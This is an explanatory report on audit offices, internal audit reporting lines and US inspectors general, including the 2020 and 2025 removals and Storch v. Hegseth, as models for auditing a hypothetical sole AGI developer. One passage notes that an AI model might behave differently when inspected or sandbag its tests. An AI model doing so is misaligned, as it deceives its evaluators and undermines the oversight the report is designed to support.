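# Inspectors general and internal audit reporting lines as models for auditing an AGI developer

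## What an audit office is, and why a sole AGI developer would need one

An audit office is a permanent unit that examines an organization's activities and reports what it finds, but does not run any of those activities. Government agencies, companies, legislatures and international organizations have audit offices, whose heads have titles such as inspector general, auditor general or chief audit executive. These offices all do much the same job, which is to tell the people who answer for an organization whether they can believe what its managers tell them.

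A company's board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace the chief executive. It needs an audit office's help because its non-executive members work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they are supposed to judge. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (here the board) answers for work done by an agent (here the executives) who knows far more about how it is going. Executives may also tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

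A legislature has the same problem with a government agency, as do member states with the staff of an international organization. In all these cases, "management" means the people who run the audited organization, whether agency heads, chief executives or project directors. The "outside body" is whoever receives the auditor's reports, is not under management's control, and could act if someone removed the auditor. A board that the chief executive dominates does not meet that definition, whatever the company's charter provides.

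An audit office's main contribution is to assess other people's reports. In Schuett's example, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the company's risks are. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how far it can trust that account, and might say that the method used to estimate the risks is flawed.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Board members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them. After an outcry inside and outside the company, some of them had to resign. Schuett sees the episode as a sign of how much an information gap between a board and its executives can matter. He grants that many details were not public, and that it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal auditor would have changed.

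### Internal audit, external audit, compliance and line management

In a restaurant chain, for example, line management is the kitchen manager who keeps the meat cold and writes down the fridge's temperature twice a day. Compliance is the food-safety team at head office, which sets the temperature limit, trains the kitchen staff and reviews the logbooks. The internal auditor takes the temperature with her own thermometer and compares her readings with the logbook. She also checks whether the food-safety team would notice a manager who fills in the whole week's temperatures on Friday afternoon, and she reports to the board. The external auditor works for an accounting firm and checks the company's annual accounts, including the value of the meat in the freezers, so a warm fridge matters to him only if spoiled stock would change the figures.

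An audit is external when the auditor does not belong to the organization, and it need not concern money. Outside specialists who test an AI company's models are doing a kind of external audit, even if some of them avoid the word "audit".

Schuett sets aside a looser meaning of "internal audit," often used in writing about AI, that covers any check a developer's staff carry out on its own systems. In corporate governance, the phrase means a specific unit that evaluates risk management and controls, is separate from senior management and reports to the board. This stricter meaning is the one that matters for independence. Engineers who test a model they have just built are doing internal audit only in the looser sense.

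The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, the profession's standard-setting body, turned this division of labour into a scheme known as the three lines model:

1. Operations: the people who deliver the product or service and own the risks that come with it.
2. Risk and compliance: specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the people in operations.
3. Internal audit: a unit that gives the board independent assurance about the work of everyone else.

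The scheme dates from 2013, when it was called the "three lines of defense". According to Schuett, most listed companies have adopted it. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised it in 2020 and again in July 2026, and its *Statements of Position* (2026) keeps internal audit as the independent third line.

The risk-management writer Norman Marks doubts that the newest version of the model changes any decision a board would make. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, he complains that the model's definition of risk and compliance roles has become so wide that almost any expert in a company fits it. An information security team, for instance, operates controls and also advises other people on theirs, so it seems to sit in two lines. The 2026 version lists no example functions, whereas the 2013 version listed six.

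He has a point about the boundary between operations and risk specialists, but the boundary between risk specialists and internal audit matters more for an audit office. According to the institute's 2020 text, people who do risk and compliance work are "never fully independent from management", even when they have a direct line to the board, because their work feeds into management's decisions. The safety team at an AI developer is usually in this position. If it designs a model's safeguards, tests them and advises on the release, it has a stake in the outcome. Even if its members are scrupulous and its tests are excellent, the board would still want a check by someone who had no part in the work.

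Keeping auditors out of management means they cannot fix the problems they find. Under the 2020 model, internal auditors make no management decisions and decline to vouch for any activity they ran recently. An audit office with the power to halt a training run would be making one of the project's largest decisions, and would then have to audit that decision.

### Seven parts of independence

Schuett observes that internal audit is independent of senior management in theory, but that in practice senior managers often find informal ways to influence it. How much influence they have depends on who appoints the auditor, who can remove the auditor, how long the term is, who sets the budget, what the auditor may see, who receives the reports, and what happens after a finding. Some of these make up the auditor's "reporting line", which is the rule for whom the auditor answers to, both for findings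 and for pay, budget and appraisal.

The most demanding answers come from the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the association of national audit offices, which endorsed a list of eight principles at a congress in Mexico in 2007. The table sets the provisions of INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), the current edition, beside the institute's 2020 model for companies. ("SAI" stands for supreme audit institution.)

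| Part of independence | National audit office (INTOSAI) | Internal audit in a company (IIA, 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A process that ensures independence from the executive | The board sees to the hiring |
| Removal | The same standard as for appointment, plus immunity from prosecution for official acts | The board sees to the firing |
| Length of term | Fixed, and long enough to work without fear of retaliation | Not among the board's listed duties |
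| Budget | The legislature ensures proper resources; the executive does not control them | The board approves the audit plan and funds it |
| Access to information | Timely, direct and free access to all necessary documents | Unfettered access to people, resources and data |
| Who receives reports | The legislature or another proper authority, after which the office may publish | The board, with private sessions that exclude management, and also management |
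| After a finding | The legislature or governing board reviews it; the office tracks whether anyone has acted | The board considers it; management stays responsible for the risk |

These parts can fail separately. A long term protects an auditor little if management can end it at any time. Even strong protection against removal is less effective if the term is short and renewable, because an auditor who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Managers who cannot dismiss an auditor can still leave the office without staff, which is presumably why INTOSAI gives audit offices a right to appeal directly to the legislature when their funding is insufficient.

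Lack of access is probably the hardest failure to spot from outside. Everyone can see when management dismisses an auditor, but an auditor who never learns that a set of test results exists will write a clean report in good faith. The remaining two parts determine whether the report has any effect. If findings go only to the managers concerned, the auditor is in effect their consultant. Companies can extend reporting beyond the board. In Britain, the Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence* mentions that internal audit can also give assurance to sector regulators and external auditors. Even then, most auditors can only recommend action, so someone else must have the power to act and be willing to use it.

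INTOSAI's column describes an ideal. The declaration acknowledges that no national audit office meets every one of its provisions, and that a state institution cannot be absolutely independent of the state. All seven parts also depend on a law that spells out the office's independence in detail and a mandate broad enough to cover what needs examining. Unless legislation specifically requires otherwise, that mandate covers how a government carries out its policy, not the policy itself. By that rule, an auditor would examine whether the builders of a very powerful AI system kept to the conditions that they, or the law, had set, but would not rule on whether anyone ought to build it.

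Four families of audit office combine the seven parts in different ways. US inspectors general work inside federal agencies and report both to the agency head and to Congress. President Donald Trump severely tested this arrangement when he removed inspectors general in 2020 and 2025. Legislative audit offices, such as the US Government Accountability Office, belong to the legislature and examine the executive from outside. The oversight offices of international organizations are part of the organization's staff but also report to its member states. In companies, the chief audit executive answers to the audit committee, a group of board members who oversee financial reporting, the external auditor and usually internal audit.

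### The sole AGI developer

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A sole AGI developer is the only company, state project or consortium building such a system, with no rival near its level.

A sole AGI developer is hypothetical and may never exist. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of model ability. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article on an Indian news site, reported that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched 12 models between them in the six weeks to 18 November. Chinese companies compete as well.

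A sole AGI developer could emerge in several ways. One company might pull so far ahead that the others give up, or several might merge their efforts. The most closely studied route is a government takeover of the field. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the United States brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The paper takes no position on whether this is likely or wise, and reports that experts disagree about the likelihood. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The paper also sketches a legal path. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the project absorbed the supply of computing power,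 nobody else could train a leading model, so formal nationalization would be unnecessary. Whether the act would extend that far in practice is contested.

Her project still has foreign competitors, so it is "sole" only within one country. The definition here is stricter and requires that the developer have no rival anywhere. A single national project could set one group of danger thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would profit from the pause. Fear of a foreign adversary might still tempt it to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. A developer with no rivals would not have that reason to accept risks, but it would still have ordinary ones, such as deadlines, careers and people's reluctance to hear that something they built is unsafe.

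A sole AGI developer has a greater need for an auditor because outsiders lose many other sources of information. When several companies build similar systems, outsiders can compare them. If three developers find that their models can help with a cyberattack and the fourth reports no such thing, somebody will ask the fourth how it ran the test. Employees who dislike what they see can take their skills, and some of their knowledge of normal practice, to a competitor. With only one developer, outsiders have little to compare and specialists have few other places to work. The outside body then depends almost entirely on management's account.

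One obvious thing to ask an auditor is whether the safety tests took place as management described them. Schuett notes that the people who evaluate a model during development are often the people building it, who have reasons to play down a worrying result. An auditor would want to know which tests the staff skipped, how often they repeated a test before they got a welcome result, and who decided what the results meant.

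An auditor would also ask how warnings reach the project's leadership. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to leadership at regular intervals, at every set increase in effective computing power (computation adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model shows any of a list of dangerous abilities. An auditor can check compliance with rules like these in a fairly traditional way, by comparing the records of computer use with the reports and looking for gaps.

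An audit office would also check who can give instructions to the most capable models and who can change what those models may do. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the project's board must approve a new model before staff use it internally, and again before anyone gives it access to further systems or data. An auditor would compare those approvals with the actual accounts and permissions, looking for unauthorized users and for uses that went beyond what the board allowed. Ordinary companies also audit access to their computer systems, but the stakes would be much higher at a sole AGI developer. By definition, no one outside it would have a comparable AI system, so a small group with private use of that system could hold an advantage that nobody else could check.

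Some of this work goes beyond what auditors normally do, because an AI model might behave differently when it is being inspected. It might deliberately perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". The results could then be fully and accurately recorded and still be wrong about what the model can do. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing inspectors general or the Government Accountability Office have the technical expertise to investigate such failures, and Schuett finds few candidates anywhere who know both AI and auditing.

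## Inspectors general: auditors who answer to the agency and to Congress

About 13,800 people carried out audits and investigations in more than 70 offices of US inspectors general (IGs) in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from the IGs' joint council, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE).

The system rests on the Inspector General Act, which Congress passed in October 1978, four years after President Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate. A House committee began work on the idea in 1976, and executive agencies uniformly opposed it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The Senate committee, quoted in Garvey's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (2021), reasoned that officials will "not always identify or come forward with evidence of failings" in their own programmes,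 so the job should go to an outsider with no stake in them. The act at first covered a handful of agencies, and in 1988 Congress extended it to smaller bodies such as the Peace Corps and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### An auditor inside the agency

In a cabinet department or other large agency, the president nominates the IG and the Senate confirms the nominee. Under the U.S. Code, IGs must be chosen without regard to political affiliation and solely for their integrity and their ability in fields such as accounting, law or investigations. The Inspector General Act sets no term of office.

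The IG works under the "general supervision" of the agency head, but the law gives the head much less authority than an ordinary boss has. The head may not prevent the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. Nobody below the head's deputy may supervise the IG. A transport secretary, for example, can ask the IG to look into a late bridge project and can complain about the report, but cannot call off an audit of a favourite contractor.

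One federal appeals court described the agency head's supervision of IGs as "nominal". The Supreme Court gave it more weight in 1999, when it treated an IG's office as part of the agency, acting on its behalf. Garvey describes IGs as responsible to "different masters", which seems fair, since the president can dismiss them, the agency head supervises them, and Congress expects to hear from them.

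IGs may recommend corrections but cannot order them, and an agency head may not give them responsibility for running the programmes they audit. In 1993 a federal appeals court reasoned that an IG who took over an agency's regulatory compliance work would lose the objectivity the job depends on. The Institute of Internal Auditors keeps company auditors out of management for much the same reason.

The law entitles IGs to timely access to all the agency's records, and to prompt access to its head and staff. They can subpoena information from outside the federal government, such as a contractor's invoices, and courts will enforce those subpoenas. They cannot subpoena a federal agency and have to use other procedures. Agencies do not always honour the right of access, and in 2014 IGs complained about this at a House hearing.

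The law fixes the salary of an IG appointed by the president and forbids bonuses, so the agency head cannot reward a lenient report with extra pay. These IGs also get legal advice from a lawyer who reports to them or to another IG. An IG office's budget is less secure. CIGIE counts 22 offices without a dedicated appropriation, and the president's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included funding for only seven of them.

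### What Congress hears, and how soon

Every IG writes a report twice a year, covering the six months ending March 31 and September 30. The agency head has 30 days to send it to Congress, and may add comments but not change the text. Under the U.S. Code, the report must describe the significant problems the office found and identify recommendations that the agency has not completed. It must also describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the IG's independence, for example by restricting the office's budget or delaying access to documents. Agencies have 12 months to finish acting on a recommendation. If they miss that deadline, another part of the U.S. Code requires the IG to keep listing the matter in later reports.

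Individual recommendations reach Congress sooner. The IG sends each document containing a recommendation to the agency head and the relevant congressional committees, and must post it online within three days unless the law forbids disclosure.

IGs use a "seven-day letter" for emergencies. An IG who learns of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it to the agency head immediately, and the head then has seven calendar days to send the report to the relevant congressional committees, with any comments. If an IG reports on a Monday that a government laboratory has lost track of a dangerous pathogen, Congress should have the report and the head's response by the following Monday. The head cannot legally withhold the report for being embarrassing.

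This gives management a fair chance to reply and forces the head to take a position in writing. It also relies on the head, who may have the most to lose, to pass the information on. IGs can talk to Congress without going through the head, and one told a Senate committee in 1998 that information must reach Congress without prior clearance from the agency or the administration. But an IG who holds secret material may have only the official route through the head.

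### Powers to stop an audit

Some agency heads can lawfully block an IG's work. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense may stop an audit, investigation or subpoena that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary must first determine that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The IG then has 30 days to tell Congress about the block, and the secretary has another 30 days to send reasons, so Congress may wait two months for an explanation while the audit is blocked.

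The treasury secretary has a similar power under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code. The timetable is tighter for four defence intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency. If the secretary of defense stops one of their IGs, the secretary must give the committees the reasons within seven days, and the IG may send their own comments.

Under these rules, Congress learns that an audit has stopped and is given a reason, but it doesn't learn what the audit would have found. In a state AGI project, much of the information an auditor most needed would probably fall into categories like these, so a project director with the defense secretary's power could block much of the audit office's work without breaking any rule.

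### The complaint of August 2019

The best-known blockage involved no formal power to stop an IG. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the IG of the intelligence community, under a procedure that resembles the seven-day letter. The complaint alleged that President Trump was using his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election, in part by pressing its president to investigate Joe Biden.

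An intelligence employee who wants to bring an "urgent concern" to Congress can first give it to the IG. The IG has 14 days to judge whether the concern appears credible and then sends it to the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. The director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress.

Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director, on 26 August. Maguire had until 2 September to pass it on. Instead he consulted lawyers at the White House and the Justice Department. In an opinion dated 3 September, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, concluded that Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint. The office based its argument on the definition of an urgent concern, which covers problems in an intelligence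 activity under the director's authority. The lawyers reasoned that a president's call to a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity and that the president was not a member of the intelligence community.

Atkinson disagreed. He argued that protecting elections from foreign interference was one of the director's main responsibilities, so an alleged request for such interference fell within them. Dozens of other IGs later supported him in a letter from CIGIE. They objected that the law left the judgement of urgency to the IG, and that people would stop coming forward if an agency head could reopen that judgement. Maguire said in his defence that the case had no precedent and that he had no power to waive the president's executive privilege over the call.

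Atkinson did not believe he could send the complaint to Congress himself. On 9 September he wrote to tell the House intelligence committee that it existed, without revealing its contents. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena four days later, and the press reported the story. The committees received the complaint on 25 September, 23 days after the deadline.

The block lasted three weeks because officials who served the president controlled every step after the IG's decision. It ended because Atkinson could still tell Congress that a complaint was being withheld. It probably also helped that the committee's chairman came from the opposing party and so had a reason to use his subpoena. If Atkinson had needed Maguire's permission to mention the complaint, the committee might not have known what to ask for. Trump removed Atkinson the following April.

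### What inspectors general achieve

Most IG work is about money and attracts much less attention. In its latest annual results, issued on 3 February, CIGIE (2026) reported that the IGs identified potential savings of $65.6 billion in fiscal year 2025 against combined budgets of about $3.9 billion, or roughly $17 for every dollar spent. The IGs issued 1,999 audit and evaluation reports, and their investigations contributed to 3,957 successful prosecutions.

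| Component | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Funds that agencies could put to better use | $22.9 billion | Money that agencies could use more efficiently if they followed the IG's advice |
| Questioned costs | $22.1 billion | Spending that the IG considers improper, unnecessary or poorly documented |
| Investigative receivables and recoveries | $20.6 billion | Fines, restitution and settlements, plus voluntary repayments |

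These savings are only potential, though the trade publication MeriTalk reported the previous year's total, $71.1 billion, as money that IGs had "saved". In 2025 more than two-thirds of the total came from recommendations, which agencies are free to reject. A questioned cost may also reflect only missing paperwork. The agriculture department's IG questioned more than $548 million in grants, some or all of which may have been spent properly, because the department could not show how it had checked the spending of 15 recipients.

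CIGIE acknowledges that more than one office may report the results of the same defence contract audit. The investigative figures mostly count money that offenders have been ordered or have agreed to pay, and people convicted of fraud cannot always pay.

The totals also vary widely from year to year. The "better use" figure fell by about two-thirds, from $74.6 billion in 2023 to $26.4 billion in 2024, but the IGs' usefulness surely did not fall that much. CIGIE's ten-year table also seems to contain a misplaced decimal point. It lists the 2018 figure as about $21 million, while the neighbouring years suggest $21 billion. The ten-year total includes the smaller figure, which would make it about $21 billion too low.

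The share of recommendations that agencies leave open would be better evidence of whether audits change anything, but CIGIE's government-wide statistical tables count recommendations when IGs make them and do not track whether they remain open. Each office has to identify its own open recommendations.

The $17 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the measurable savings than to an estimate of them. Counting only investigations, the figure would be about $5 per dollar of the IGs' whole budget, if everyone paid what they owed. But no table includes the fraud that people never attempted because they expected an audit.

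Savings figures are also weak evidence of independence, since an IG can recover money from dishonest contractors without investigating the agency's leaders. A case at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, is more relevant. Its IG investigated senior officials, although journalists had already reported harassment at the agency in 2023. The IG reported that some of them had behaved inappropriately. None of the five officials under review still works there.

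### How the removal rule changed

The president has always been able to remove a presidentially appointed IG. Congress has changed how much the president must explain a removal, and when.

An early House version of the 1978 act required the president to tell Congress the reasons for a removal. The Justice Department objected that even this would improperly restrict the president's power to dismiss officials. The House replaced the requirement with an investigation by the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, but the Senate restored the requirement and the House agreed. The president could still give the reasons after the removal. The Senate committee wrote that it expected a better justification than that the IG had embarrassed the executive, but it did not put that expectation into the law.

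The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 required the president to send written reasons to both houses at least 30 days before removing an IG. This gives Congress a month to change the president's mind but does not limit the reasons. The House had also approved for-cause removal, under which a president may dismiss an official only for listed reasons such as neglect or misconduct, but that proposal failed. IGs had disagreed over a proposal to combine it with fixed terms, and some people feared that it would isolate an IG from the agency head.

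The 2008 rule was easy to satisfy. In 2009 President Barack Obama told Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Gerald Walpin, the IG of a national service agency, and put him on leave for the 30 days. Walpin sued and lost. A federal appeals court held that Obama's explanation met the statute's minimal requirements. It also suggested that the law only postponed Walpin's removal and gave him no right to keep working in the meantime.

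Congress dealt with both points in the Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022. Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) summarizes the main rules now in force:

- The president must give Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for the removal, still 30 days in advance.
- In most cases the president must give 15 days' notice before putting an IG on leave. The president cannot do so during the 30 days before a removal without finding that the IG poses a threat to employees or to the government's interests.
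- The IG's "first assistant" normally becomes the acting IG. The president may choose someone else only from within the IG offices, and must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons.
- The acting IG must report to Congress within 15 days on the work that was in progress when the IG left.

The legal scholars Bob Bauer and Jack Goldsmith, whose analysis appears in *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action* (Yale Journal on Regulation), expected that requiring detailed reasons for dismissing an IG would have little effect by itself. They thought the limits on who can serve as acting IG mattered most. A president gains less from dismissing an IG if a career auditor from the same office takes over. Previously, the replacement could be an official from the department under audit.

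Bauer and Goldsmith's point about incentives is persuasive, but they assume that the provision covers dismissal, which is arguable. It applies when an IG "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to do the job, and does not explicitly mention dismissal. The journal's commentary, written before the removals of 2025, is more favorable to the old rule because so many IGs had kept their jobs when a new president arrived.

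### Boards and postal governors

In the smaller bodies that joined the system in 1988, the agency head usually appoints the IG and can remove the IG, with the same notice to Congress. The director of the Peace Corps, for example, can dismiss the person who audits the director's work. If a board or commission runs the body, the U.S. Code requires two-thirds of its members to agree in writing to remove the IG. On a five-member commission, a chair who wants to do so must persuade three colleagues. The 2022 act extended the two-thirds rule to putting an IG on leave, according to the copy of the amendments on CustomsMobile, an unofficial legal website.

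The Postal Service has the strictest rule for removing an inspector general. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that removal requires cause and the agreement of seven of the nine governors.

| Type of body | Who appoints the IG | Who can remove the IG | Limit on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet department or other large agency | President, with Senate confirmation | President | None |
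| Smaller body with a single head, such as the Peace Corps | The head | The head | None |
| Smaller body under a board or commission | Usually the board or commission | Two-thirds of the members | None |
| Postal Service | The governors | Seven of nine governors | Cause required |

Requiring board members to agree to an IG's removal mainly protects the IG from a single hostile superior. The protection is weaker if the members all have the same reason to keep a finding quiet, or if they all owe their seats to the same person. The Postal Service's rule requires the agreement of seven governors rather than a proportion of those in office, so read literally, it would make removal impossible whenever fewer than seven were in office. Garvey notes that the rule may be unconstitutional, because the president can remove the governors themselves only for cause.

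Even this IG is not fully protected from the governors who supervise the office. They can forbid an audit that needs certain sensitive information, such as the identity of a confidential source, if they find this necessary to prevent its disclosure. They must give the IG their reasons in writing, and the IG must send Congress a copy within 30 days.

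## The removals of inspectors general in 2020 and 2025

Soon after taking office in January 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed the inspectors general (IGs) he had inherited from Jimmy Carter. Goldsmith (2025), in *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General*, counts 15, including acting IGs. The law did not yet require advance notice, but Congress still objected, and The Bulwark's *Trump vs. the Inspectors General* describes the committee hearing that followed. The chairman, Representative Fountain, complained that the dismissals made IGs look like political appointees, who expect to leave with the president who chose them. Reagan later rehired some of the dismissed IGs.

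For the next four decades, incoming presidents mostly left IGs in place. Barack Obama and Joe Biden removed one each. They could lawfully have dismissed many more, but custom and the trouble they could expect from Congress restrained them.

### Six weeks in 2020

Between 3 April and 15 May 2020, Donald Trump removed two confirmed inspectors general and moved to replace three acting ones. The table draws partly on *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, a page by American Oversight, a group that investigates his administration.

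| IG | Post | What Trump did | Work in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Atkinson | Confirmed IG, intelligence community | Removed him | Had told Congress about the Ukraine complaint |
| Glenn Fine | Acting IG, Defense Department | Chose a different acting IG | Was about to lead oversight of some $2 trillion in pandemic aid |
| Christi Grimm | Acting IG, Department of Health and Human Services | Nominated a replacement | Had reported shortages of tests and medical supplies |
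| Steve Linick | Confirmed IG, State Department | Removed him | Was investigating alleged misconduct by the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo |
| Mitch Behm | Acting IG, Transportation Department | Chose a different acting IG | According to House Democrats, was investigating whether the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, had favoured her husband's state, Kentucky |

Trump gave Congress the required 30 days' notice before removing Atkinson and Linick, and explained that he had lost confidence in them. Obama had given much the same explanation for removing Gerald Walpin in 2009, and a court had accepted it. Atkinson and Linick spent the 30 days on leave, so they could not finish their work, although Congress had time to object.

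Acting IGs were easier to replace. Fine could lead the pandemic oversight only while he headed an IG's office, so Trump ended his role by choosing someone else for the Defense Department post. Trump did not have to justify this to Congress. He also replaced Behm with Howard Elliott, who kept his other job running one of the agencies that the transportation IG audits. American Oversight counts Grimm among the IGs Trump fired, but she kept running her office because the Senate never confirmed his nominee to succeed her. She became the confirmed IG under Biden.

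It is hard to prove why Trump turned against any of the five, because a "loss of confidence" is compatible with any motive. All of them had produced, or might soon produce, something awkward for his administration, and Atkinson said publicly that Trump had fired him for handling the complaint properly.

In December 2022, Congress passed the Securing Inspector General Independence Act, which Goldsmith regards as mainly a response to Trump's first-term removals. The act requires detailed reasons for a removal, limits the use of leave and restricts acting IGs, and each of these provisions corresponds to something Trump did in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), the president's notice must also disclose any open or completed inquiry into the IG. That would help Congress judge a claim that the IG had misbehaved.

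### The emails of 24 January 2025

On the evening of Friday 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 IGs by email. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reproduces the text of the emails, which were two sentences long and identical except for the department's name. In them, Sergio Gor, who ran the White House personnel office, told each IG that "due to changing priorities" their position was terminated immediately, and thanked them for their service.

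The agency heads then cut off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Trump had not notified Congress. Hannibal Ware, the IG of the Small Business Administration and chair of the IGs' joint council, CIGIE, wrote back to Gor that the emails were not legally sufficient to dismiss Senate-confirmed IGs. At the Department of Agriculture, Phyllis Fong refused to leave. The Bulwark reports that officials had to remove her from her office, though a Trump spokesperson said she left on her own.

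The next day Trump defended the dismissals as "a very common thing to do". He said that he did not know the IGs, but that some people thought some of them were unfair or were not doing the job. He promised that their successors would have some independence. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) quotes a White House statement that called the IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" who had turned the justice system against their political enemies, although the dismissal emails contained no accusations against anyone.

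Trump had a precedent in Reagan, but it was 44 years old and predated Congress's notice requirement. "Changing priorities" is an odd reason to dismiss an auditor, whose job is to check whatever the agency is doing, though it would be a natural reason to replace a policymaker. One of the dismissed IGs told Pasternak that anyone who promotes an administration's priorities cannot do independent oversight.

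If Trump wanted IGs who would examine different things, he could have written to Congress, given that reason for each office and waited a month. Goldsmith thought this requirement was easy to satisfy, so he did not consider the removals themselves the most important issue.

American Oversight suggests another motive. Some of the dismissed IGs had looked into companies controlled by Elon Musk, an ally Trump had chosen to oversee government cuts. Robert Storch's office at the Defense Department had opened a review of whether SpaceX followed reporting rules meant to protect state secrets. Fong's office had investigated Neuralink, which makes brain implants.

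This is weak evidence. IGs in large departments do work that involves most big contractors, so dismissing 17 of them will interrupt some inquiry into almost any large business. The Transportation Department had acted against a Musk company, and its dismissed IG, Eric Soskin, filed a court brief supporting the government.

### Dismissals after unwelcome reports

Some later removals look more like retaliation, because they came soon after a particular finding. On 10 February 2025, the office of Paul Martin, IG of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), published a warning about $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid that the agency had committed but not yet paid out. The administration had furloughed or placed on leave more than 90 percent of the staff in the bureau concerned, which Martin's office said weakened the vetting of aid recipients and the monitoring of their work. Trump dismissed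 Martin the next day.

At the Department of Education, René Rocque became acting IG when Trump dismissed her boss, Sandra Bruce. On 23 May Rocque wrote to House committees that the department was refusing and delaying access to documents and staff as she tried to examine the effects of large staff cuts. Pasternak dates her removal to 4 June. Trump did write to Congress this time, and the Congressional Record for 5 June lists his message naming Heidi Semann as acting IG.

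Joe Allen led the IG's office at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose director had accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud. Allen gave federal prosecutors information related to those accusations. According to press reports that Pasternak cites, he was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office when Trump dismissed him in early November.

Three IGs lost their posts shortly after reporting a problem or while preparing to do so. The timing doesn't establish the motive. The administration was already dismantling USAID, for instance, and might have dismissed Martin anyway. But any acting IG could conclude that reporting a problem risks removal. Pasternak counts at least 21 removals from January 2025 to March 2026.

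### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the IGs sued on 12 February 2025, in *Storch v. Hegseth*. They argued that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act by failing to notify Congress 30 days in advance and by giving no substantive, case-specific reasons for the removals. They asked the court to declare that they still held their posts, to stop the government from obstructing them, and to award back pay.

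Government lawyers argued that the limits on removal were unconstitutional. Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* reports that they also argued that a president who notifies Congress can dismiss an IG without waiting 30 days. Even if correct, the second argument could help only a president who had sent a notice. The top Republican and top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee had written to Trump asking for the notice and the reasons for the dismissals. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reported that he had still not replied when the court ruled in September.

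Judge Ana Reyes issued that ruling on 24 September 2025. She wrote that Trump's violation of the act was "obvious", but she refused to reinstate the IGs.

To get the court order they wanted, the IGs had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that an ordinary legal remedy such as back pay could not fix. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* quotes Judge Reyes's reasoning. If Trump had obeyed the law, the IGs would have worked for another 30 days and then left, and Reyes held that losing those 30 days was not irreparable. If she reinstated the IGs, Trump could also send Congress a proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

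At a hearing in March she had also worried that he could put them on leave for that month. The 2022 act makes this harder than it was in 2020, because the president must first find that the IG poses a threat. But a president determined to keep an IG out of the building could still make that finding and leave the IG to challenge it.

The ruling exposes a weakness in any rule that requires only notice. The court measured the IGs' loss by what the law had guaranteed them, one more month in the job. Congress arguably lost more, because it missed its chance to object while the IGs were still in office. But Congress as a body did not sue. Chuck Schumer and 28 other Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting the IGs, while the Republican majority filed none.

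A month could matter much more at an AGI developer. If management dismissed the auditor just before it planned to deploy a new system, a court might well find that the lost month caused irreparable harm. The court would still have to address Reyes's other objection, that management could dismiss the auditor again using the correct procedure.

Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court (2026) reversed the lower court's judgment for the commissioner. The IGs' case resumed in July. Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and to schedule a conference for the week of 24 August. Eighteen months after the emails, she had not yet decided whether the government owed the eight IGs any money.

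Another dismissed official had more success in court. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* describes an October 2026 decision about a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department dismissed in July 2025 without giving a reason. Judge Jesse Furman reinstated her retroactively and awarded her back pay up to the date in December 2025 when she accepted another job.

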